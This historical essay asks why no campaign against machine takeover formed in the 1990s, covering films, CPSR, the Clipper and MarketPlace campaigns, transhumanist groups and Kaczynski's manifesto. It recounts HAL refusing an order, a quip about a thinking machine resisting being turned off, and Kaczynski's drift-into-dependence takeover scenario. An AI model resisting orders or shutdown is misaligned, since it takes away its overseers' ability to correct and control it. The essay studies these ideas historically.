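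The films drew very large audiences. *Terminator 2* took about $205 million in North American cinemas, which comes to nearly 50 million tickets at the average 1991 price of just over $4. The same calculation gives roughly 34 million tickets for *The Matrix* and 25 million for *WarGames*. Ticket sales are only a rough guide to audience size, because some people went twice and many others watched on video or television. Sales for *2001* are harder to estimate because it returned to cinemas several times.

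### HAL's birthday

In Clarke's novel, HAL became operational on 12 January 1997 (in the film, the year is 1992). The MIT Press marked the date with *HAL's Legacy*, a book of essays in which experts compared the film with real computing. The date and the book gave newspapers and magazines a reason to write about HAL, and scientists to interview, four months before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The Irish Times' *Happy birthday, HAL* (1997) mentions "numerous articles" about the birthday.

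Most reporters measured real computers against HAL. Garfinkel considered HAL's abilities one at a time. He expected speech recognition to reach HAL's level by 2001, and found vision programs that could do each of HAL's visual tasks separately but none that could do them all. He saw understanding as the real obstacle and expected it to take ten to thirty years. When he started the article, he thought breakthroughs were five to ten years away, but by the end he doubted that anyone would see a sentient machine for another thirty. The Daily Telegraph's *Hal's heir* (1997), on the cover of the paper's digital supplement, also asked how close anyone was to building a computer like HAL. In March, the editor of the book, David Stork, was still answering that question in two public lectures at the University at Buffalo.

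Computers at this point compared badly with HAL, which made the danger look remote. The Los Angeles Times said that the smartest machines could not tell a cat from a dog, and that nightmares of computers seizing control were now "reserved for the truly delusional". It paraphrased the philosopher Daniel Dennett as saying that the prospect of machines enslaving people was exceedingly remote, and that the real question was whether people would feel obliged to rely on machines that outperformed them. Rodney Brooks of MIT said that his field's "big dream of creating a Hal failed".

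The same article came close to seriously discussing control. The novelist William Gibson said that nobody feared a PC that was too clever, but that people did worry about huge interconnected systems which "in some ways do have lives of their own". Clarke, speaking to the paper by telephone from Sri Lanka, said the question was whether HAL would be a tool or an independent entity, and that "we'll just have to let the future decide". An AI-risk movement would have started from the view that people should decide that question beforehand.

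In the Independent, Arthur quoted Roger Schank, an AI researcher who had worked at Yale, who argued that HAL was impossible. Schank pointed to HAL's reply when Bowman asks it to open the doors: "I'm sorry, Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that." HAL says "can't" when it means "won't". Schank thought a machine could learn this kind of politeness only by going through many conflicts between its own goals and other people's, and no computer had done so. This may be a good reason to doubt that a computer would talk like HAL, but it is a poor reason to think one would obey, because a machine could refuse an order without being polite.

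Many of the articles also joked about the anniversary or celebrated it. Arthur ended by reporting that neural networks could now learn as well as a worm, which was "better than the average light switch". The Irish Times began with a translation program that had turned *The Grapes of Wrath* into "The Angry Raisins". At MIT, guests ate a cake decorated with HAL's red lens, according to MIT News' *Scientists, fans mark HAL's birthday* (1997). The speakers included Marvin Minsky, who had advised Kubrick on the set, and Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team. Minsky said no computer could put things together as well as an average four-year-old.

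Garfinkel, too, ended with a joke. Once people have built a computer that can think and learn, he wrote, "we better not threaten to turn it off". He had explained why earlier in the article, and a worried researcher could have made the same point seriously, but he used it as a lighthearted end to a birthday tribute.

The lens on the cover of that issue also caught the attention of Greg Burch, a member of the Extropians' email list. In *AI*, a short message to the list, Burch (1997) recommended the magazine, but he was most interested in a set of old quotations that suggested to him that Kubrick had long had a clear vision of "transhumanity". The Extropians were among the few people in 1997 who expected machines like HAL, and Burch wrote as a fan.

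By October 1999 *The Matrix* had given reporters a newer reference. Salon opened its profile of Warwick with the film's human batteries and continued, "But hey, that's just Hollywood science fiction, right? Wrong, says Kevin Warwick". The opening works only if readers already think a machine takeover happens only in films.

### Did films create the fear?

Films probably spread an existing fear to millions of people who would never have read Samuel Butler. Butler was writing about the rule of machines before cinema existed, and Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", had the robots destroy their masters.

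The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran the best test of this and described it in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They also asked which popular science-fiction films and series on a list each person had seen. A randomly chosen half got the film questions first, so that killer robots would be fresh in their minds. Young and Carpenter also called the weapons "killer robots" for some people but not for others.

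Neither change made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and they were more opposed still if the film questions came first. The first result could easily have another cause, because science fiction fans may differ from other people in many ways. The second is better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to get the film questions first, but it applies only to the keenest fans. Carpenter concluded elsewhere that campaigners against the weapons were channelling a fear people already had.

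A smaller experiment measured attitudes after people watched a whole film. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films released in 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief makes friends with the robot that looks after him, while the comparison film has no robots. The students answered a questionnaire right afterwards and again about two weeks later.

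Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* felt they had a much clearer idea of what such robots were for. They scored a full point higher on a five-point scale, and the difference had hardly shrunk two weeks later. But their willingness to use one was only 0.16 points higher at first and 0.12 points higher later, differences that chance could easily explain. With so few students, the true effect on willingness just after the film could have been anything from a drop of about a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds. The film's robot was also friendly, and Appel and colleagues accept that a film about dangerous technology might have had a more negative effect.

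These studies are an imperfect guide to the 1990s. Both took place decades later, and neither asked about a machine takeover. Experiments like these can measure the effect of one more film or reminder, but they would miss any unease that films had built up gradually since childhood. By 1991 nearly every American adult had probably come across a rebellious robot, so both groups would share that unease, and even a larger experiment would show no difference.

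Comparing countries might get around this problem. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts Western machines like the Terminator with those in Japanese fiction, which are more often friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon. If films create the fear, Japan should have had less of it. Testing this would require 1990s polls that asked people in Japan and a Western country about an AI takeover, and none are known. *Scary Robots*, a more recent survey, examined how far the British public believed utopian and dystopian stories about AI, but its answers cannot show what audiences thought when *Terminator 2* came out.

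### A film with a movement behind it

Researchers did survey the audience of another frightening film. On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States and its effects on people in and around Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million people watched it that evening, according to *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012). *Terminator 2* took months to sell its 50 million tickets.

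An anti-nuclear movement was also already in place to make use of the film. Hundreds of thousands of people had marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, and polls that year put support for a nuclear freeze as high as eight in ten. Freeze groups got advance copies of the film and organised viewing parties. They wrote a manual for local members who might be interviewed, with advice on preparing good quotes about how people could help stop the arms race. Members of one group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, appeared on more than 150 television and 100 radio programmes around the time of the broadcast.

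David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that *The Day After* did not address how to prevent a nuclear war. He was right, and *Terminator 2* likewise offered no way to prevent its war except blowing up laboratories. But unlike people frightened by Skynet, viewers of *The Day After* could get an answer from the activists they saw on television the next morning.

Even so, the film seems to have changed few opinions. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast that evening, and found much the same views on armaments and nuclear war. They also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and saw no sign of a new crusade. The one surprise was a rise in support for President Reagan. A George Washington University poll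 cited by Overpeck found no change in support for the freeze.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought such polls had missed something, so they asked about feelings and intentions as well as policy. They questioned the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again after it. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more and had less confidence that anything they did could help prevent it. Yet they were also more likely to say they meant to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the changes appeared in people who had not seen it, so the weeks of argument in the press probably also had an effect.

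The two studies can be reconciled, because people can feel worse about a danger and intend to do something about it without changing their views on policy or ever acting. In 2018 Physicians for Social Responsibility credited the film with a major role in shaping American opinion about nuclear weapons, but the surveys do not support this if "opinion" means views on policy.

The film did affect President Reagan, who wrote in his diary that it was "very effective and left me greatly depressed". He took a more conciliatory approach to Moscow from the autumn of 1983, though a historian interviewed by the Open University thinks the film mostly reflected the mood of the time. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan sped up research on missile defence and kept insisting on deploying new American missiles in Europe.

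*The Day After* may understate how much a film can increase a less familiar fear. If eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze, the film had few people left to persuade, whereas fear of intelligent machines had more room to grow. But the case is evidence against the idea that a frightening film can start a movement by itself. Overpeck concludes that the existing nuclear debate shaped the film and the response to it, and that both sides used the film for their own ends.

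### Did films make the fear easy to dismiss?

The opposite claim is that films harmed the cause, because anyone who warned about a takeover sounded like someone who had taken *Terminator 2* too seriously. The tone of the birthday articles supports this, as does the way the New York Times linked AI with science fiction in the early 1990s.

Some experimental evidence supports this too. Appel and colleagues cite work by the psychologist David Rapp and others, who gave people stories containing information and then asked them questions about the real world. People used what they had read to answer, but less when the story was set in a fantastic world than in an ordinary one. They seem to have kept some of what they learned from fantasy separate from their beliefs about the real world. A viewer might do the same with Skynet, and remember how it took over without considering whether anything similar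 could happen.

This evidence does not test the claim directly. A direct test would be to show one group a film about a machine takeover and another group something else, then give both the same sober warning from a scientist and compare how seriously they take it. Nobody appears to have done this in the 1990s, and the later studies described here did not do it either.

The Royal Society's report is often cautious about films, but it is not independent evidence of their effects. It draws on four workshops in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 academics, journalists, policymakers and others. Participants thought that false fears could distract the public from existing problems, such as bias in automated decisions, and observed that British news media usually illustrated articles about AI safety with the Terminator. But some who discussed nuclear power said extreme fears had been partly helpful,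 because they encouraged engineers to make safety part of their working culture. Nuclear engineers also had real accidents to learn from, at Windscale in 1957 and Chernobyl in 1986, while AI in the 1990s had no equivalent.

Officials took some of what they saw in films seriously. Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983 and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether someone could really break into the military's most sensitive computers. The general looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of the government's computers and telecommunications. It dealt with intruders like the boy in the film, but not with giving a computer control of the missiles, as the Air Force does in the film.

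## Which groups campaigned about computers in the 1990s, and on what?

Computers had many organised critics in the 1990s, who fought over consumer databases and the government's power to listen to telephone calls, and sometimes won. Some of them had campaigned in the 1980s against letting AI control weapons. But nobody campaigned about a machine takeover. The two groups that talked most about superhuman machines wanted to prepare for them or join them, and the people who wanted to get rid of computers also objected to television and nuclear power.

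### Computers and nuclear war

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) came closest to campaigning about the dangers of AI, though it did so mainly before 1990. It began in 1981 as a mailing list for people worried about nuclear war at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California. Severo Ornstein, one of the founders, had worked on the computers of an American air-defence system. The members modelled CPSR on Physicians for Social Responsibility, which had local chapters and relied on its members' professional authority (Finn and DuPont, 2020, *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*). By early 1983 CPSR had an office and a newsletter.

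Two military programmes from that year became its targets. In March President Reagan announced his missile defence programme, soon nicknamed "Star Wars". In October *Strategic Computing* (1983) set out a plan by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for a new generation of "machine intelligence technology", with $600 million for the first five years. DARPA promised the Army self-driving vehicles, the Air Force an electronic assistant for overloaded pilots, and the Navy a system that would forecast events in a battle and suggest what to do. For defence against nuclear missiles, DARPA expected commanders to place "almost complete reliance" on automated systems.

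Ornstein and two colleagues, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, answered for CPSR in an essay that Computers and People (1985) reprinted. They thought the plan's reasoning was circular. Battles had become so fast that commanders needed computers, but existing computers could not handle unexpected events, so commanders still needed people. People could not keep up, so DARPA wanted smarter computers. Ornstein and his colleagues replied that reliable decisions might be impossible in such conditions, whether computers or humans made them.

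Their technical argument was that an AI system without common sense may react bizarrely to anything its programmers did not foresee. Someone who gives a friend directions to her house does not explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tyre, because the friend can work that out from a lifetime of other experience. Nobody can write all of that knowledge down in advance, since nobody knows which part of it will matter. American missile-warning computers had already reacted to a moonrise and to a flock of geese, and once an operator put a training tape on the wrong drive, so the system treated a simulation as a real attack. Each time, people had been able to step in before anyone launched a counterattack.

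The essay also retold an exchange from a Senate hearing in April 1984. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake, and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden said Cooper had convinced him of one thing, that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

Another of CPSR's objections to missile defence was that nobody could test the software properly before the war it was meant for. David Parnas, a computer scientist on the programme's advisory panel, resigned in 1985 because he thought its goals were unattainable, and CPSR sold copies of his papers. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky recalls making the case that year in The Atlantic, probably for the first time in a popular magazine, and covering an MIT debate on it for CPSR's newsletter.

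Speaking out had professional consequences. The organisers of a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and some members lost opportunities because so much research depended on military money. *Computing, research, and war*, a 1989 article by teachers of a course on military computing at the University of California, Irvine, reports that researchers who took up such questions had trouble finding jobs or promotion.

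It isn't clear how much CPSR achieved. DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle in 1987 and nobody ever built Reagan's missile shield, but both projects also had serious technical problems.

CPSR in the mid-1980s nevertheless comes close to the definition of an AI-risk movement. It was a standing organisation with members, and its leaders argued in 1984 against using AI for decisions in "situations of potentially devastating consequence". But its members did not fear a takeover by machines. They thought AI was dangerous because it was stupid, and that the people who sold it to generals had exaggerated what it could do. Terry Winograd, later CPSR's president, had written one of the most admired early programs for understanding English, but he argued in a 1986 book that computers could not really understand language. CPSR could not have warned that machines would become too clever to control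 without contradicting the argument that had made its name.

### Why CPSR changed the subject

By 1990 the danger that had brought CPSR's members together seemed to be passing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock back from six minutes before midnight to ten in April 1990, and to seventeen in 1991. CPSR had reached its peak of 3,100 paying members and 21 chapters in 1988–89, just as its money from foundations ran out. Membership fell to 2,100 in 1991 and 1,800 in 1995. When its executive director left, CPSR could not afford to replace him immediately.

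The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a new organisation that defended civil liberties online, rescued Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) in 1990. In one of its first acts, EFF gave CPSR $275,000 for work on civil liberties, the largest donation CPSR ever received. EFF's founders were John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead; Mitch Kapor, who had founded the software company Lotus; and the programmer John Gilmore. The FBI had questioned Barlow about some stolen computer code. According to Computer-Mediated Communication Magazine (1994), he described the interview in an online discussion group, including how he had to explain to the agent what hacking was. Kapor read the post and replied, and they agreed to start an organisation.

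The next issue of CPSR's newsletter had a great deal of writing by Barlow and EFF and almost nothing on its usual subjects. Finn and DuPont attribute the change to the thaw in the Cold War, a shortage of money, the departure of founding members, and a growing belief in Silicon Valley that computers would set people free. CPSR, which had at first wanted less computing in dangerous places, now often wanted more computing, on better terms.

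CPSR's drift towards civil liberties had started before EFF existed. Gary Chapman, CPSR's executive director, recalled that the subject got into the newsletter almost by accident in the mid-1980s, because he and Ornstein wanted more variety and received good articles on it. In 1988 CPSR criticised an upgrade to the FBI's national crime database, partly with its old argument that the system was unreliable and might pick out the wrong people. The FBI then dropped a feature that would have let it track people who had not been charged with a crime, and CPSR got public credit. Its missile campaign had produced no victory as clear. EFF's money probably mattered most because it determined which of CPSR's many interests could support a paid staff.

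Some of the older members objected. Winograd complained in 1991 that lawyers were producing most of the civil liberties work, using arguments that had little to do with what computer professionals knew, and he suggested splitting the group in two. Ornstein agreed that CPSR had no special expertise in this area. Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the old programme on "reliability and risk", because computers still ran critical military systems despite what had happened to the Soviet Union.

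A campaign about AI could have grown out of that programme, which had members who understood the technology and ten years' practice at explaining it to the public. But it had no donor like EFF, and because the AI winter had set in, there was no new project like Strategic Computing to oppose.

### Lotus MarketPlace

While CPSR was arguing about its future, its Washington office under Marc Rotenberg was learning to win campaigns. In April 1990 Lotus and Equifax, one of the largest American credit bureaus, announced a product called MarketPlace: Households. For $695, a small business could buy a compact disc covering 120 million people in 80 million households, according to *Target Marketing* (1990). The disc listed each person's name, address, and details such as age and estimated income, so a restaurant owner could print a list of well-off young people who lived nearby.

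Most of this information was already on sale to large companies, so the protests took Lotus by surprise. The American Civil Liberties Union condemned the database, and Rotenberg said, "It simply shouldn't be allowed on the market." Reason's *Secrets for Sale* reports about 30,000 complaints to Lotus, many by e-mail, which was still unusual. Some people asked Lotus to remove their names, and customers threatened to stop buying its best-selling spreadsheet.

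On 23 January 1991, about two months before the discs were due to ship, Lotus and Equifax cancelled the product. In their announcement, carried by TELECOM Digest, they blamed public misunderstanding and the cost of dealing with the privacy problem. Lotus president Jim Manzi was more direct in the Los Angeles Times' *Lotus and Equifax Dump Consumer Data Project* (1991), citing "the volume and tenor" of the complaints.

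The 30,000 complaints amounted to one for every 4,000 people listed on the disc. That was enough to make Lotus withdraw it, because the company sold other products to the same public and had little reason to risk its reputation for a side product. The protesters could ask one company to withdraw one disc before March, without having to persuade anyone about the future of privacy.

### The Clipper chip

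The second campaign had a stronger opponent, the US government. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, a device for scrambling telephone calls. Two government agencies would hold the keys for unscrambling the calls, and police with a warrant could obtain the keys and listen in. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed the scrambling method and kept it secret, so independent experts could not freely look for weaknesses.

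MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics and the Law on the Electronic Frontier* (2005) quotes both critics and serious defenders of Clipper. Dorothy Denning, a computer security specialist, wrote that if the critics succeeded, terrorists and organised criminals would be able to communicate beyond the reach of any lawful wiretap. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer, mocked the opponents as people who had missed Woodstock because they "had too much trig homework".

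CPSR first organised experts, announcing on 27 January 1994 that more than three dozen cryptographers and other specialists had asked President Clinton to abandon the Clipper plan (CPSR 1994). The administration adopted it anyway on 4 February. CPSR meanwhile started a petition that people could sign by e-mail, which passed 10,000 signatures within two weeks (Banisar 1994, *Clipper Petition Passes 10,000*).

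The petition had more than 47,000 signatures by 29 April, when CPSR's *Clipper Petition Delivered to White House* (1994) announced its delivery. The signers included people at over 1,300 companies and 850 colleges and universities, and almost 1,000 people at NASA, in the armed forces or elsewhere in government. CPSR could also cite a Time/CNN poll in which 80% of Americans opposed Clipper. Pollsters apparently never asked about a takeover by machines. The petition eventually passed 50,000 signatures, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a new body that CPSR helped to set up and announced on the day of the delivery.

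EFF supplied much of the rhetoric. Barlow called Clipper an attempt at "imperial control over cyberspace", and his article spread from one e-mail list to another. Computer-Mediated Communication Magazine, in an analysis that year, credited the campaign with a good story about Big Brother and his spies facing a crowd of nerds. Readers persuaded by the article could sign CPSR's petition by sending a message.

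On 20 July Vice-President Gore retreated on Clipper in a letter to a member of Congress, Maria Cantwell. EFF's notice, which Weaver (1994) forwarded in *Clipper news*, described the letter as "several large, quick steps back". The petition was only part of the reason. Few people had a reason to buy a Clipper telephone, since it could not scramble a conversation with an ordinary one, and Matt Blaze of Bell Labs had found a way to defeat the government's access. The administration kept the principle of government access and moved on to a software version, so the campaigners had to fight again.

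It helped campaigners that Clipper and MarketPlace were named products, that a particular body could withdraw each one, and that each had a timetable that made people act promptly. Someone who feared an AI takeover in 1994 could not have said which product to cancel. Deep Blue had a famous owner and a fixed date in 1997, but nobody could plausibly have asked IBM to call off a chess match for public safety.

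CPSR itself declined despite these campaigns. Rotenberg went on to lead EPIC, and EFF's grant had run out by about 1994. Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records* (2025) describes CPSR as internationally prominent in the 1990s, with branches in at least 30 countries, but its paying membership was falling. It dissolved in 2013, and the closure notice, Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, attributed this to a general decline of membership organisations. The notice also quoted Norbert Wiener, after whom CPSR had named its annual prize. The quotation came from his 1960 article on machines that people might be unable to stop, but the passage was about the responsibilities of scientists.

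### The groups that expected superhuman machines

The Foresight Institute probably had the best reason of any organisation to campaign about a takeover. Eric Drexler, an engineer, and Christine Peterson founded it in California in 1986. Its main subject was nanotechnology, which Drexler used to mean molecule-sized machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In *Engines of Creation*, also published in 1986, he wrote that these replicators and thinking machines both threatened life on earth, and that machines seemed likely to surpass people within a few decades.

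Drexler did not want to stop the research, however. He rejected national bans for the same reason Vinge later did, and he thought a worldwide ban would be extremely hard to verify. He hoped that democracies would stay ahead, cooperate, and have defences ready before anyone needed them. He also wanted society to get better at judging technical claims. One of his proposals was the "fact forum", in which experts on opposite sides of a dispute would work out, before a referee, what they could agree on. Another was a hypertext system in which any reader could attach a criticism to any statement.

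In the 1990s Foresight held conferences on nanotechnology and gave prizes for progress in it. In 1999 it began drafting safety guidelines, including a rule against building replicators that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Developers could have followed this rule straight away, much as programmers could have tried the rules that Weld and Etzioni proposed for software agents in 1994. But compliance was voluntary, and Foresight seems to have produced no comparable rules for AI in that decade. Most of its members wanted nanotechnology to be developed, and asking politicians to restrict AI would have invited restrictions on nanotechnology too.

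The Extropians were even more enthusiastic. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the group's history, dates the group's beginning to 1988, when Max More and a friend who called himself T. O. Morrow published 50 copies of a magazine called *Extropy*. An e-mail list followed in 1991. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, the two men founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. It held its first conference in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994. Hans Moravec gave the main speech, on how robots would inevitably supersede humans, and Drexler also spoke.

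By this time the Extropians had much of what a movement needs, including leaders, a meeting place and press attention. The Observer (1995) put them on a cover and described their T-shirts, special handshake and greeting, "Upward and Outward!" They had also thought about superhuman machines for longer than almost anyone else.

The Extropians, though, wanted to remove limits. An earlier version of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) called for an end to "political, cultural, biological, and psychological limits" on what people could become, and for expansion into the universe "without end". The 1998 version defined the group's aim as increasing "extropy", which included a system's intelligence and its capacity for improvement. By that definition, a machine more intelligent than any human was an achievement. More believed that free markets produced order by themselves and that governments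 interfered with it, so he was unlikely to ask a government to regulate AI.

Extropians argued with one another on their e-mail list, and some discussed what could go wrong. One regular participant went on to found the Singularity Institute in 2000. But in the 1990s, the people who took superhuman machines most seriously were mostly their keenest supporters.

### The opponents of technology

Kirkpatrick Sale, an American writer, was the best-known of the neo-Luddites, critics who rejected modern technology as a whole and took their name from the English machine-breakers of the 1810s. In January 1995 he smashed a computer with a sledgehammer on a stage in New York. His history of the original Luddites, *Rebels Against the Future*, came out the same year.

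Computers were only one of the neo-Luddites' targets. Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist, published notes for a neo-Luddite manifesto in 1990 and proposed dismantling nuclear, chemical and computer technologies, along with television and genetic engineering. She objected that making computers harmed people, and that computers strengthened central authority and cut their users off from direct experience, all of which could happen even if the machines did exactly what their owners wanted.

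Sale expected a different kind of catastrophe. In a 1995 interview with Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired, he bet $1,000 that industrial civilisation would collapse by 2020 through economic breakdown, war between rich and poor, and environmental disaster. The referee later decided that Kelly had won. If the whole system was about to collapse, there was little point in negotiating with the Pentagon about one part of it. Nor could any official have granted the neo-Luddites' demands. A few hundred sympathisers met in Barnesville, Ohio, in April 1996, but the meeting was about living more simply, and they had no bill for Congress to pass.

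Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor whom the FBI called the Unabomber, wrote the decade's most widely distributed argument about machine control. Beginning in 1978, he planted and posted bombs that killed three people and injured 23 others, including David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. In 1995 he offered to stop killing people if a leading newspaper printed his essay *Industrial Society and Its Future*. The Washington Post printed it on 19 September, sharing the cost with the New York Times, after the attorney general and the director of the FBI recommended it. Kaczynski's brother recognised the ideas, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski the following April.

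Only a few of the 232 numbered paragraphs in Kaczynski's essay deal with intelligent machines. He asks the reader to suppose that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people, and then considers two possibilities.

In the first, people let the machines make the decisions. Kaczynski thought people would drift into this, rather than deliberately hand over power or have the machines seize it. They would accept more and more machine decisions because these gave better results than human ones, until society became too complicated for people to run without the machines. People could not then switch the machines off, because they would depend on them so heavily that doing so would amount to suicide.

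In the second possibility, people keep control, but only a small elite controls the large systems. The elite no longer needs anyone else's work, so it decides whether the rest of humanity survives. It might exterminate them, or look after them kindly and give them hobbies, and they would live like pets.

Kaczynski's argument about drift is better than most of what the press printed about Deep Blue. It closes the gap in Kevin Warwick's version because it doesn't require machines to have aims of their own. Each step toward dependence could be sensible by itself, which also explains why nobody would stop. But dependence does not always mean loss of control. Modern cities depend on electricity, yet governments still decide who may run the grid and what operators may charge. To show that machine decisions would be different, Kaczynski had to assume that people would lose the ability to check them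 and would do nothing to preserve it.

Kaczynski's argument fails mainly in its remedy. Someone who accepted everything he wrote about drift could still ask for laws that kept certain decisions in human hands, or for engineers to keep systems simple enough to inspect. Kaczynski ruled out reform because he believed that nobody could separate the good parts of technology from the bad. Modern medicine, for instance, depends on chemistry, computers and a rich industrial economy. He therefore wanted a revolution to bring down the whole industrial system, but very few readers who worried about computers wanted to give up modern medicine.

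Nobody seems to have run a poll or an experiment on whether the Unabomber's murders discredited the argument in his essay, so the evidence is a few published reactions, which are surprisingly respectful. Robert Wright, who later wrote Time's cover story on thinking machines, suggested in Time in August 1995 that there was a little of the Unabomber in most people. Kirkpatrick Sale, writing in The Nation that September, condemned the bombings but thought the essay's opening claim, that the Industrial Revolution had been a disaster, belonged at the top of the political agenda. In 1998 the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in the New York Times that the essay was not the work of a madman, and compared it with well-known political philosophy. These writers were mostly interested in modern life in general and gave little attention to the essay's passage on intelligent machines.

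The best evidence on that passage comes from Bill Joy's public warning of 2000. Ray Kurzweil had quoted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and named its author on the following page. Joy was troubled by it before he knew who had written it. After learning that it was Kaczynski, he still saw some merit in the reasoning, though he felt he had to say that he was no apologist for Kaczynski and that Gelernter was a friend. Joy was only one reader, but his reaction suggests that the murders made the argument embarrassing to cite but not unconvincing. Computer scientists were probably the most embarrassed, since Kaczynski had tried to kill people like them, and a campaign would have needed them to vouch for it.

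This is at most part of the reason nobody campaigned about a computer takeover. There was no such campaign before 1995 either, when hardly anyone knew what Kaczynski believed.

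## Why did cloning, asteroids and the year 2000 bug bring action when machine takeover did not?

In the 1990s governments acted on several dangers that had hurt nobody and that most people knew from fiction. President Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning less than two weeks after newspapers reported that scientists had cloned a sheep. Congress pushed NASA into searching for large asteroids, although the chance of one hitting the earth in the next century was perhaps one in a few thousand. So the lack of action on machine takeover needs more explanation than that it seemed far away or sounded like a film. The main difference was that for cloning, asteroids and the year 2000 bug, somebody could name a practical next step and an institution able to take it, and the people who believed in the danger wanted to prevent it.

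### Eight explanations

The history so far suggests eight reasons why nobody built a movement against machine takeover.

- The danger seemed remote. Krauthammer, the most alarmed columnist of 1997, thought machines with a will of their own were perhaps centuries away.
- Experts denied it, or declined to discuss it.
- It had harmed nobody. Deep Blue had hurt only Kasparov's pride.
- Nobody named a remedy or a target. Most of those who predicted a takeover recommended brain implants or resignation.
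- The people who believed in it welcomed it or thought it inevitable.
- Fiction made it hard to take seriously.
- Other alarms crowded it out, since the public can worry about only so much at once.
- Nobody paid for organisers.

An explanation is in trouble if the same obstacle stood in the way of another alarm and people acted on that one anyway.

### Cloning

On 23 February 1997 newspapers reported that scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had cloned an adult sheep. They had removed the nucleus from one ewe's egg, fused the egg with a cell from another ewe's udder, and implanted the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. The lamb, Dolly, had the genes of the ewe that supplied the udder cell. The scientists had used 277 eggs to get one lamb.

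The next day Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission for a report within 90 days, according to Congressional Digest's *Recent Action on Human Cloning Legislation* (1998). On 4 March he ordered the head of every federal department and agency not to fund human cloning, in the White House's *Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997). At the same time he asked privately funded researchers to stop such work voluntarily until the commission and the country had thought about it, in *Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (Clinton, 1997).

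The government already refused to pay for much research on human embryos. But as Seachrist explained in the trade publication BioWorld, the existing rules did not explicitly cover embryos that someone meant to implant, and they did not bind every agency. Clinton's order closed those gaps. Palca (1997), in *Clinton And Cloning*, called it pre-emptive because no federal project was trying to clone a person. In June the commission recommended a law against cloning a child. Congress never passed one, though California did that year. NIH, the agency that funds most American medical research, still lists the 1997 ban in its grants policy.

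Human cloning had harmed nobody, and until February 1997 it had seemed about as remote as a machine takeover. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research* said it had long belonged to science fiction and the distant future. In the 1978 film *The Boys from Brazil*, for example, a Nazi doctor clones Hitler. Despite such plots, President Clinton treated cloning as a matter of policy within days.

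Deep Blue won its match eleven weeks after the news about Dolly, and Saletan began his list of reactions by comparing the two debates. Clinton's remark that "science often moves faster than our ability to understand its implications" would have suited either event. But a sheep is a mammal, and a scientist who wanted to clone a person could start with the procedure that produced Dolly. Human cloning therefore looked close in a way that a machine takeover did not, because Deep Blue offered no similar starting point.

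Cloning was also easy to ban, because everyone could recognise the act. Clinton had similar power over AI, since the Pentagon paid for much of the country's research in it, but to ban machines that might escape control, he would have had to specify which machines those were. He could have issued a clear ban on letting computers launch missiles, but that would have dealt with only one route to disaster.

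The cloning order also disrupted almost no existing work. Clinton said that biotechnology companies seemed glad his staff had called them and were eager to join a moratorium. They were not cloning humans anyway, and the order did not restrict research on cloning animals. A comparable pause in AI would have stopped work that companies and the armed forces were paying for.

The response to cloning was fast partly because Americans had fought over abortion for decades. Politicians already had positions on embryos, and churches had organisations ready to campaign. Many people would have objected to human cloning even if it worked perfectly, and Clinton called it a question of "morality and spirituality". Cloning is therefore an imperfect comparison, because people who feared a takeover were worried about a machine going wrong.

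### Asteroids

Asteroids are the best comparison. A large impact was extremely unlikely in anyone's lifetime, it had never happened in recorded history, and people laughed at those who warned of it.

The main danger came from objects at least one or two kilometres wide. NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, a 1992 report that Congress requested, estimated that such an object would explode with the force of about a million megatons of TNT. The impact would throw enough dust into the stratosphere to cool the planet and ruin harvests, and society might break down.

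Astronomers could estimate how often such impacts happen by counting craters on the Moon, because rocks that the Apollo astronauts brought back had given them the age of the surface. They estimated about one impact every few hundred thousand years. In *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, Chapman (1998) told Congress that an American's chance of dying from an impact was 1 in 20,000, the same as the chance of dying in an airliner crash. If an impact comes every 350,000 years and kills a quarter of humanity, each person's risk is 1 in 1.4 million per year, or 1 in 20,000 over a life of 70 years.

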